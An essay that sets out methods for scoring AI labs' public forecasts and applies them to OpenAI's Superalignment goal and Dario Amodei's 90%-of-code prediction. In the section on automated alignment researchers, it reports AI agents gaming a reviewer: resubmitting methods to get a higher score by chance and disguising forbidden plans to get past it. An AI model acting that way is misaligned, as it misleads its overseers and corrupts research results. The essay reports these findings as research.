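# How frontier AI labs' predictions about their own systems have turned out

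## How to score what a lab says about its own future systems

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2019, these companies and their staff have made many public predictions about what their own systems would do. Some concern harm, such as how people would misuse a new model or how well its safeguards would hold. Others concern progress, such as when AI would write most of a company's code. Outsiders take these predictions seriously partly because insiders, who can see a lab's unreleased models and internal results, seem well placed to know. Testing whether they do know better requires a scoring method that readers can check.

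Experts on AI have a poor record with long-range predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Armstrong and Sotala's 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. The analysis found expert forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI, because it has not arrived, and accuracy on short, precise questions may not carry over to them. Many of the labs' statements about their own systems look ahead only months or a few years, so the predicted dates for a good number of them have passed.

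Scoring one of them takes six steps:

1. Record the exact words, the speaker and the date.
2. Decide whether the words are a forecast, a goal, a conditional warning or a promise.
3. Fix the resolution criteria, the rule that says which facts make the forecast true or false.
4. Choose the date of judgment.
5. Score the forecast.
6. Compare the score with a baseline, meaning a simple or outside forecast of the same question.

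### From a quotation to a question

Scoring a prediction requires its original wording and date, because people tend to remember a forecast as closer to the outcome than it was. In *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) expected forecasters to remember "fair chance" as a low probability if the event did not happen and as a high one if it did.

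A forecast is a statement about the future that can turn out true or false, with or without a stated probability. A goal is a result that a lab says it will try to reach by a date, without saying how likely it is to succeed. Missing a goal is a failure to deliver, and it counts against the lab's foresight only if the lab also said it expected to succeed. A promise commits the lab to some conduct, and breaking it is likewise no evidence about forecasting skill. A conditional warning describes what would follow if something else happened first. If the condition is never met, there is nothing to score, and Lehner and colleagues excluded conditional events from their study.

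Real statements mix these kinds or combine several forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor's public collection of dated predictions with verdicts, quotes OpenAI: "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries." The company added that it was "pretty confident" of systems that can make more significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond, though it "could of course be wrong". These two forecasts have different dates and need separate entries.

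Neither entry can be scored yet, because "very small discoveries" has no agreed meaning. Before the outcome is known, someone has to decide who must recognise the discovery, how much human help is allowed, and whether a single case is enough. If they decide afterwards, their choice of measure can determine the verdict. For example, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code, Taylor marked the forecast "False in the relevant sense" while rejecting the number of lines as a measure.

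A grader who has to choose between two readings of a prediction after the outcome is known should show both. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* does this for a claim by the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner about frontier AI staying proprietary. The claim held on a narrow reading that covered only the very best models. The grader used a broader reading because the essay's policy conclusions depended on it, and invited readers to dispute that choice. A reader who prefers the narrow reading can change the grade without redoing the work.

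The date of judgment needs the same care. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) graded ten of its own forecasts for that year five months early, after one of them, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, seemed to have clearly failed, though on inspection the case was more ambiguous. Early grading is also biased, because a forecast that something will happen by December can be confirmed in July but can't be ruled wrong before December. Counting only the forecasts already settled in July therefore gives too much weight to events that happened. When a statement has no date, the grader has to choose one and say so, as Lehner and colleagues did for some of their documents. Some statements should be judged at two dates. For example, OpenAI's 2019 fear that its text generator GPT-2 would be misused may get a different verdict after one year than after five.

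### Scoring a stated probability

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events they call 80% likely will happen. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) makes this comparison for 85 forecasts of rain. It rained after 7% of the forecasts that gave rain less than a 20% chance, and after half of those that gave it 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones to some degree, but they were far too confident when they gave rain a high probability.

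Good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated and no help to anyone planning a picnic. The score that now carries Brier's name rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. For *n* yes-or-no forecasts it is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, and his figures need halving before anyone sets them beside modern ones.)

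The log score uses only the probability *q* that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log score} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q_i$$

With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits, and lower is better. A forecast of 50% always scores exactly one bit. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, instead uses natural logarithms and leaves out the minus sign, so higher is better.

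Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating anything other than their real belief (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Many natural-looking rules are not proper. One such rule sets the score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus applies this rule to the question of whether a fair die will show a six, and calculates that a person who says 5% scores better on average than one who gives the true figure of about 17%.

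If a lab makes ten forecasts at 80% and six come true, the squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each of the six and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for each of the four failures. The total is 0.24 + 2.56 = 2.80, and the average is 0.28. A person who said 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25.

| Probability given to all ten | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.28 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
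| 60% | 0.24 | 0.97 |

The confident forecaster was right more often than not, but still scored worse than someone who said 50% every time. The best possible score from a single probability for all ten predictions was 0.24, by saying 60%. The forecaster's score was 0.04 worse than that because of poor calibration, and 0.04 is the square of the gap between 80% and 60%. One more success would have brought the score down to 0.22, better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time.

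A score based on only a few forecasts can mislead. If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten independent events an 80% chance, six or fewer will still happen about one time in eight. A lab's forecasts are seldom independent, since several may rest on the same assumption about how fast models improve.

A single forecast proves even less. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* describes a prediction market that gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down the health law known as Obamacare. The court upheld the law, and a prize-winning journalist declared the forecast wrong, although the market had given that outcome a 25% chance. Taylor's collection includes a similar case, a probability of 0.6 that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics). None did.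 The forecast receives a penalty of 0.36 under the Brier score and 1.32 bits under the log score, but we can infer little about the forecaster from these penalties until we average them with many more.

The Brier and log scores treat near-certain forecasts differently. When a forecast made at 99% fails, the Brier penalty is 0.98, and at 99.9% it is barely higher. The log penalty rises from 6.6 bits to 10. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so a grader should pick the score before seeing the results. The log score suits a question where false certainty would do the most damage.

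### When the lab gave no number

Most lab statements come without a probability, so the simplest way to score them is as a hit, partial or miss. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded its own predictions this way since 2018. It gives a partial when a prediction was right in direction but wrong on a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company behind it. For example, the report predicted that a film made largely with AI would win major audience praise and spark a backlash. An AI short won a public vote and the cinema chain AMC then declined to screen it, but broad acclaim remained unproven, so the report graded the prediction a partial.

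Counting partly correct predictions generously can inflate a success rate. The authors graded the ten predictions from the 2025 edition as two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate is 20% if only hits count and 45% if each partial earns half a point, so any summary should include both figures.

A grade should also include a timing error, because a bare "miss" doesn't distinguish a forecast that was three months early from one that was wrong about what would happen. The timing error is the date of the event minus the predicted date, so a positive figure means the event came later than predicted. One commentator in Taylor's collection expected an openly available model as good as OpenAI's o3, small enough to fit in 256 gigabytes of graphics memory, by the third quarter of 2025. Taylor's verdict was "False, but close", because a DeepSeek model with a similar score arrived in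 the fourth quarter. The grade would be "miss, one quarter late". If the event still hasn't happened, the timing error is at least the time elapsed since the predicted date.

Timing errors of this kind explain much of the State of AI Report's record. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked the prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The report was right to keep the original grade, because anyone who acted on the forecast in 2018 would have had the wrong date, and a grader who waits for every forecast to come true will never record a miss.

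Lehner and colleagues offer a more ambitious remedy. They asked several readers to say what probability a document conveyed, whatever the readers themselves believed, and averaged the answers. Other raters, who had not seen the document, then judged whether each event had occurred. The team extracted 237 events from fourteen political forecasts, including two declassified US intelligence estimates. The three readers who covered everything agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70 on the events all three rated.

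The method was unreliable where the wording was loose. For an estimate that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq, the readers inferred 70%, 30% and 50%, and the two raters then disagreed about whether it had happened. The method needs a panel because a lone grader who turns "we expect" into 80% is mostly scoring their own guess at what the lab meant.

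### What "may" and "could" leave to score

Official bodies have tried to fix the meaning of words like "likely". Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, compares several of their tables. "Likely" means 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% for NATO. Readers often ignore the tables, and some phrases are hard to assign a useful range. People have translated "not certain" into anything from 5% to 70%. The climate panel's list omits "can" and "could", though the panel uses both repeatedly. Teigen's review lists "it cannot be ruled out" among the expressions too indeterminate to be useful.

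The word "could" has long caused trouble in intelligence work. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) opens with a briefing officer who makes three statements about a photographed site: there is an airfield there, it is "almost certainly" military, and the terrain is such that the other side "could easily lengthen the runways". Only the second can go into a calibration table. The third is about what the terrain allows, so it stays true whether or not anyone lengthens the runways.

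*Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013) reports experiments in which people described laptop batteries that last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. They said that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. Speakers use "can" for the extreme case, which is often improbable, but listeners take it to describe something probable. A lab that says its next model "could" transform science or "may" enable serious attacks can therefore leave a strong impression while making almost no claim that later events could refute.

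A statement that something "could" happen should not count as a hit if the event happens or as a miss if it doesn't. Part of such a statement can sometimes still be scored. "The model could help an attacker do X" is a claim about the model's ability, which testing can show to be true or false. Whether attackers then used that ability is a separate question, and the lab may not have addressed it.

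### Choosing a baseline

Forecasting 50% every time earns a score of 0.25, which is often too easy to beat. If a type of event happens 5% of the time, a person who always says 5% scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual cases. The State of AI Report makes the same point about its own list: most of its predictions are for unusual events, so getting half right is better than it sounds. In 1950, Brier compared ten rain forecasts with a constant forecast of 30%, the observed frequency of rain. Halved to the modern scale, the forecasters scored about 0.10 and the constant forecast 0.21, which is evidence of skill.

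A baseline for a statement about AI might be a published trend continued unchanged, or outside forecasters' median prediction on the day of the statement. It has to cover the same question and use only information that was public that day. Scores on different sets of questions can't be compared, since one set may have been easier.

### Where the cases come from

Suppose a lab made 100 forecasts and 50 came true. A critic could publish ten of the misses, and the lab could publish ten of the hits. Both lists would be accurate, but they would suggest success rates of 0% and 100% when the real rate was 50%. Famous predictions are also a biased sample, because people remember predictions for being badly wrong or startlingly right.

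*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count by the research project AI Impacts of around 1,300 public predictions "of varying levels of quality", made by 2018, about when human-level AI would arrive. It is hard to sample such predictions fairly. Taylor calls her yearly list "a convenience sample" and says that she prefers specific, near-term predictions because they can be evaluated sooner. The ones she could grade for 2025 mostly overestimated AI's advances, but she cautions that people who expect AI to impress soon are more likely to make notable near-term predictions. Her list is a good place to find predictions with dates and wording, but it cannot show that AI forecasters in general are too optimistic.

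The State of AI Report avoids part of this problem by publishing a fixed list of predictions each year and grading every one. By its own count, its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 include 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% were full hits. But its authors chose the questions, so the hit rate depends on how difficult those questions were as well as on forecasting skill.

No lab's forecasts come in a complete list like this. The nearest substitute is to choose a set of documents in advance, such as every safety report one company published over two years, and extract each dated statement by a written rule, as Lehner and colleagues did with political documents. Well-known cases gathered any other way can show how a particular forecast failed and which kinds of error recur, but not what percentage of a lab's forecasts were right.

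### How a lab differs from a weather forecaster

The scoring rules come from weather forecasting, where forecasters can't affect what they predict. A lab's position differs from theirs in four ways, and each changes what a score means.

A lab can see its own unreleased work. OpenAI based its forecast of more significant discoveries on what "our research progress appears to indicate", which no outsider could inspect. Such access may improve a forecast, but it may also make it less of a forecast, since a company that predicts a capability "within six months" might already be testing a model that has it. The record should therefore include the forecast range, which is the time between the statement and the date it refers to, and anything later revealed about what the lab already had. The value of access is the difference between the lab's score and that of outsiders who answered the same question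 on the same day.

A lab can also cause or prevent the outcome it predicts. It decides how much to spend, when to release a model and who may use it, so a forecast about its own products is partly a plan. A lab may also act to prevent what it warns about. If it warns that releasing a model would lead to misuse, holds the model back and sees no misuse, the result is equally consistent with a false alarm and a successful precaution. Scorers should record such a case as "condition not met" and give credit to neither the lab nor its critics.

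When a lab grades its own predictions, its staff choose the measure, and often only the lab holds the data that would settle the question. The State of AI Report, which also grades its own predictions, tells readers to treat its "partial" verdicts "with appropriate suspicion" and prints a justification beside every verdict. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a forecasting survey in which the organiser ruled on the outcomes and kept his own name off the leaderboard. Lehner and colleagues used blind raters, which is a stricter safeguard. A lab could easily adopt any of these practices, and a hit it awards itself without them deserves less weight.

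Finally, proper scores reward honesty only when a forecaster cares about nothing except the score, and a lab also gains from being believed. Suppose that a lab believes an event has probability *q*, receives the Brier penalty, and gains a benefit *b*, through investment or attention, for each unit of probability it announces. It then does best to announce *q* + *b*/2 (up to the limit of 1). If *b* is 0.4, a lab that believes 60% announces 80%, like the overconfident forecaster in the worked example. Whether *b* is positive or negative is not obvious in advance, since a company raising money may gain from forecasts of rapid progress, while one that fears regulation may gain from playing down a danger. A grader should record what the speaker stood to gain without adjusting the score, because a motive to exaggerate does not make a forecast false.

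## OpenAI's four-year Superalignment goal, and how to score a goal

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment*, which set a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. Superintelligence refers to AI systems much smarter than humans, and alignment is the problem of making such systems follow human intent. OpenAI said it had no solution to this problem. It created a team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

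Alignment methods at the time depended on people judging a model's answers, and people can't reliably judge a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of compute. The team would first train this system on tasks that people find hard to assess, using other AI systems to help with the assessment. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

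Filan (2023) interviewed Leike about the plan later that month in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Leike expected to hand over the research one type of task at a time, until AI did 99% or 99.9% of the work. The automated researcher would begin by aligning an improved version of itself, which would align the next, until one could take on aligning superintelligence.

### A goal with a forecast attached

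In its announcement, OpenAI said it was "not guaranteed to succeed", which is not a forecast of success. It also said it was optimistic that "a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem", but the word "can" makes this mostly a claim about what such an effort could achieve. Leike was bolder about the plan when he told Filan, "I think it's likely to succeed", which is a forecast but gives no probability.

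He also gave two earlier targets. By mid-2025 the team should know which techniques would make an automated researcher trustworthy, and by mid-2026 it should have mostly finished building one, "assuming the capabilities are there". If AI progress was too slow, the work would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. OpenAI had already tried GPT-4, then its best model, on alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough to be useful.

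In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI explained that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved. Unlike with most goals, the company therefore can't decide by itself whether it has succeeded, although the footnote doesn't specify how many people it must convince.

The goal is easier to judge in four parts:

| Part | Statement in July 2023 | Kind of statement | What would count as success |
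|---|---|---|---|
| Team | A new team will work to solve the problem within four years | Promise | The team keeps working on it until July 2027 |
| Compute | 20% of the compute secured to date will go to the problem over four years | Promise | OpenAI's records show that it did |
| Automated researcher | Mostly done in three years, if models are capable enough | Goal with a condition | An AI system does nearly all alignment research, and people have good reason to trust it |
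| Solution | Core technical challenges solved in four years; the plan is "likely to succeed" | Goal with a forecast | The research community accepts the evidence |

### The team and the compute

The team lasted ten months. In mid-May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike resigned within days. Explaining his resignation, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). On the same day, 17 May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research.

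Four days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI had never given the team the promised compute. He cited about six people familiar with the team's work, who said that the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, even though the team's total never came close to 20%. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of compute budgets, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests for that too. Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

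The promise was vague. Leike had told Filan that the 20% was a share of all the compute OpenAI could then use, plus everything it had on order. But according to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how the company would spread the 20% over four years. It could have meant 20% every year, or 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On that last reading, OpenAI could have supplied almost nothing by May 2024 and still been on schedule. OpenAI had also pledged the compute to the problem rather than to the team, so it can count work by other teams.

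Only OpenAI has the figures that would settle the matter, and it did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They also described a different approach that put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. In Kahn's account, they did not address the 20%.

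The team is a clear miss. The compute is only a probable miss, because the evidence comes from anonymous people who mostly knew the team's side of the argument. But several of them agreed with one another and with what Leike said under his own name, and they spoke despite fearing they would lose their jobs or their shares in the company.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Altman and then had to take him back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both could be true, but the timing affects the score. An upheaval few people would have predicted is a better excuse for a broken promise than a shortage that already existed when OpenAI was using the pledge to recruit researchers.

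### What an abandoned goal shows about foresight

The solution can't be graded as a miss before July 2027. Even then, a miss would reveal less about OpenAI's technical judgment than it seems to. Leaving aside the chance of a solution without the promised effort, the forecast has two factors:

$$P(\text{solved}) = P(\text{effort sustained}) \times P(\text{solved} \mid \text{effort sustained})$$

Suppose someone at OpenAI gave an 80% chance that the company would sustain the effort and a 75% chance that a sustained effort would succeed. Their forecast of success would then be 60%. When OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and, by Kahn's account, withheld the compute, it ended the effort without testing whether a sustained one would succeed. The outcome therefore can't show whether the 75% estimate was better than a sceptic's estimate of 5%. OpenAI failed to keep its commitment, but that is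 weak evidence about whether its researchers understood how hard alignment is.

One reply is that the forecast includes a prediction of what the company itself will do. OpenAI didn't make its goal conditional on continued funding. Insiders should also have known more about future funding than about any other factor, since OpenAI's leaders would decide it.

Leike told Filan that he was "pretty optimistic" that the team could get more compute than its 20% if it needed more and had a good way to use it. Kahn reported that the team couldn't get even that share. One source said that the shortage stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, although it published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one.

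The reply works against OpenAI as a company, which made the promise and controlled the budget. It is weaker against Leike, who was wrong about his employer but may still have been right about the research. A grader should therefore score the follow-through as a miss and leave open, for now, whether the plan would have worked.

Some researchers avoid the problem by stating the conditions their predictions depend on. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% given international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

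### What outsiders were asked

Outsiders began forecasting the goal's outcome on the day of the announcement. NMorrison (2023), in *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, asked Metaculus users whether OpenAI would claim success by 30 June 2027. The forecast was 1% in September 2025, from 215 people, and was still 1% in June 2026. If no announcement comes, the Brier penalty will be 0.0001 for a forecast of 1% and more than 0.25 for Leike's "likely", if that is read as any probability above 50%.

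That comparison is unfair to Leike, because the forecasters knew by 2025 that the team was gone, while he was speaking in July 2023. The right baseline would be the forecast from that month. The forecasting question also differs from his, because OpenAI could announce a solution that other researchers reject, or solve the problem without announcing it.

Manifold, a play-money prediction market, hosted a stricter version called *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, with Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about alignment, as the judge. The rules also counted the end of the team as a failure unless Yudkowsky believed it had already succeeded, so traders had to predict whether OpenAI would keep the team as well as whether the research would succeed. The market resolved to NO on 20 May, apparently because the team had dissolved.

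A second market, *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, resolved to NO on 17 May, although its cut-off was the start of 2027. According to its description, the outcome depended on whether OpenAI would be publicly known to have made a breakthrough by then. Other teams at the company could still have made one, so the early NO is good evidence about the project but not about the technology.

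### Automated alignment researchers in 2026

By 2026 Leike was working on the same problem at Anthropic, which also produced the best public test of his idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that make other models behave better.

They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure:

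- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's refusals
- obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- claims that the source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
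- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five more agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests, and the agents could read one another's results before trying again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests.

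The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}$$

Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower overall score when results are uneven. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap on three tests would have an ordinary average of 35% but a geometric mean of only 22%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

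On all ten failures, the top-ranked method improved the model on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are strong evidence that AI can do this kind of research, because an agent that had only gamed the visible tests would have struggled to produce them.

The comparison with human researchers is weaker. Twenty-eight researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Chen and colleagues do not treat this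 as a direct comparison and note that researchers at frontier labs might have done better.

Another result is more relevant to Leike's plan. The team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the AI choose its own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. At least on problems with clear tests, the AI did not need an experienced researcher to tell it where to start.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This resembles OpenAI's proposal to have one model align a stronger one. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimising the same audit score that the researchers reported.

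The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), counting only confirmed cases. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and a few disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. The true rate could be higher, because another copy of Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases and would have missed any cheating that the first scan did not flag.

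### How far this goes towards the 2023 goal

Leike told Filan that alignment research consists of ordinary engineering, such as running experiments, and deciding which experiments are worth running on a problem that experts still find confusing. He expected the whole field to automate the first kind of task and wanted his team to concentrate on the second.

By Leike's own account, the first half of that forecast has held up well. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he wrote that Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

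He was less positive about the second half. His team had spent much of 2025 on important tasks with no clear measure of success and had made little progress. He described an automated alignment researcher as "in sight", so nobody had built one six months before the mid-2026 target. Chen and colleagues published about a month after that date, and their system works only where a good test already exists. The automated researcher therefore scores a partial as a forecast of what the technology would allow and a miss as an OpenAI project. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety* records that in October 2025 the company gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

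Leike's essay describes another insider forecast, an internal memo he wrote early in 2025 because deceptive behaviour in new models worried him. He now says the memo "didn't age well". Anthropic's later models did much better on the company's automated audits. He also says he is more optimistic about alignment than ever, but stresses that current models are the easy case because people can still read and understand what they produce.

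His target had also become narrower. The 2023 goal was to solve superintelligence alignment by 2027, using an automated researcher. In 2026 he wrote that "our job is not to align superintelligence directly", only to build a trustworthy system that can do the research as well as people can. A grader has to use the 2023 wording, because the newer target would make the original goal look closer to completion than it is.

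People also disagree about whether they could recognise such a system. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could fail even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. Much alignment research involves judgments that are hard to check, so the AI's work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and the developers would wrongly believe they had succeeded. A reader who replied to Leike's essay argued that human science catches mistakes partly because different groups make different ones, whereas many copies of one model are likely to make the same ones.

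This objection matters for the footnote in OpenAI's announcement, because a community can be convinced and still be wrong. OpenAI doesn't yet claim to have convinced anyone. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star". The 2023 footnote required something close to a convincing safety case for superintelligence, and OpenAI was still working towards safety cases for the models it was training.

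In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI explained that it depends heavily on isolating its models during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. Less than two weeks later, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits could loosen as confidence in alignment grows. The Superalignment goal is still formally open, with about seven months left, but judging by OpenAI's own statements, the company will very likely miss it.

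Leike said in 2023 that if the team missed its goal, "we have to tell the public". With the team gone, that duty falls to OpenAI. Traders on a small Manifold market, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, put the chance that the company will admit this after 2027 at 23%, even though it would only have to say that it hasn't solved the problem yet but expects to.

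## When AI would write most of the code

Few lab forecasts include both a number and a date. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave both in March 2025, when an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked him about AI and jobs. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months, "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

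The 90% claim is a forecast, and its window ran from June to September 2025. The claim about "essentially all" code contains the word "may", so a grader should leave it unscored, although people often repeat it as a prediction. Amodei gave no probability for either claim, though a few minutes earlier he had put his confidence in a much broader forecast of AI progress at "maybe 70 or 80 percent".

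He also said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, settle its overall design and judge whether that design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they kept these tasks, but he thought it would eventually take them over too.

### Whose code, and which code

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it, and the verdict depends on both.

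If he meant all professional code, the forecast failed badly, though the evidence is patchy because nobody counts all the code. In September 2025, two columnists at The Information used Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. The result was an F, with an estimate that AI wrote only 20–25% of the code that reached production. This is weak evidence, because the estimate was a chatbot's summary of industry surveys.

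Better figures support the same conclusion. Microsoft's chief executive put AI's share of his company's code at about 30% in April 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to spot AI-generated functions in the programming language Python and ran it on over 30 million sets of changes that 160,097 developers had saved to GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. According to Nolan, they found a share of about 29% in the United States and lower shares elsewhere. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) put the share at 20–40% in most businesses other than Anthropic.

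Google was well ahead of that range but still short of 90%. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, 2024). The share reached 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

At least one company outside the AI labs reached about 90%, though seven months after Amodei's window closed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm that gave its engineers AI tools without usage limits. By April 2026 the firm labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before it joins the shared code. The researchers treat the firm as an unusually favourable case.

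On a more charitable reading, Amodei's forecast applied only to merged code at Anthropic, meaning code that engineers have added to the company's shared codebase. Ryan Greenblatt examined this version seven months after the forecast, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He estimated that AI was writing about 50% of merged lines, based on Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff.

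Anthropic published its own count in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, eight months after the window closed. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files that other software generates automatically. Claude's true share may therefore have passed 90% by May 2026, but Greenblatt's estimate makes it very unlikely that it had done so by September 2025.

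The forecast looks more accurate if it covers any useful code at Anthropic. Engineers write a lot of code that they never merge, such as a script that plots the results of one experiment, and AI is especially good at producing it. Greenblatt thought that including such code would bring the October share closer to 90% than to 50%. Anthropic later explained that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code. If Amodei's forecast did too, it may have been right on time or a few months early, but nobody outside the company can check, because Anthropic has given no measured count of that wider category. Greenblatt doubts that most listeners would have understood Amodei this way.

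Amodei was probably right about the Anthropic teams with the highest share of AI-written code. Greenblatt accepted that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams. This is an easy test to pass, since anyone can choose the teams after seeing the numbers.

Amodei used the forecast to answer a question about employment, so his argument depends mostly on how much code AI writes for programmers in general. Anthropic's engineers build the tool and have good reason to use it heavily, so their use is a poor guide to other programmers' use. As Greenblatt acknowledges, testing the forecast against merged code at Anthropic is already generous. It is also the easiest test to score, because the company can measure the share written by AI and has published a figure.

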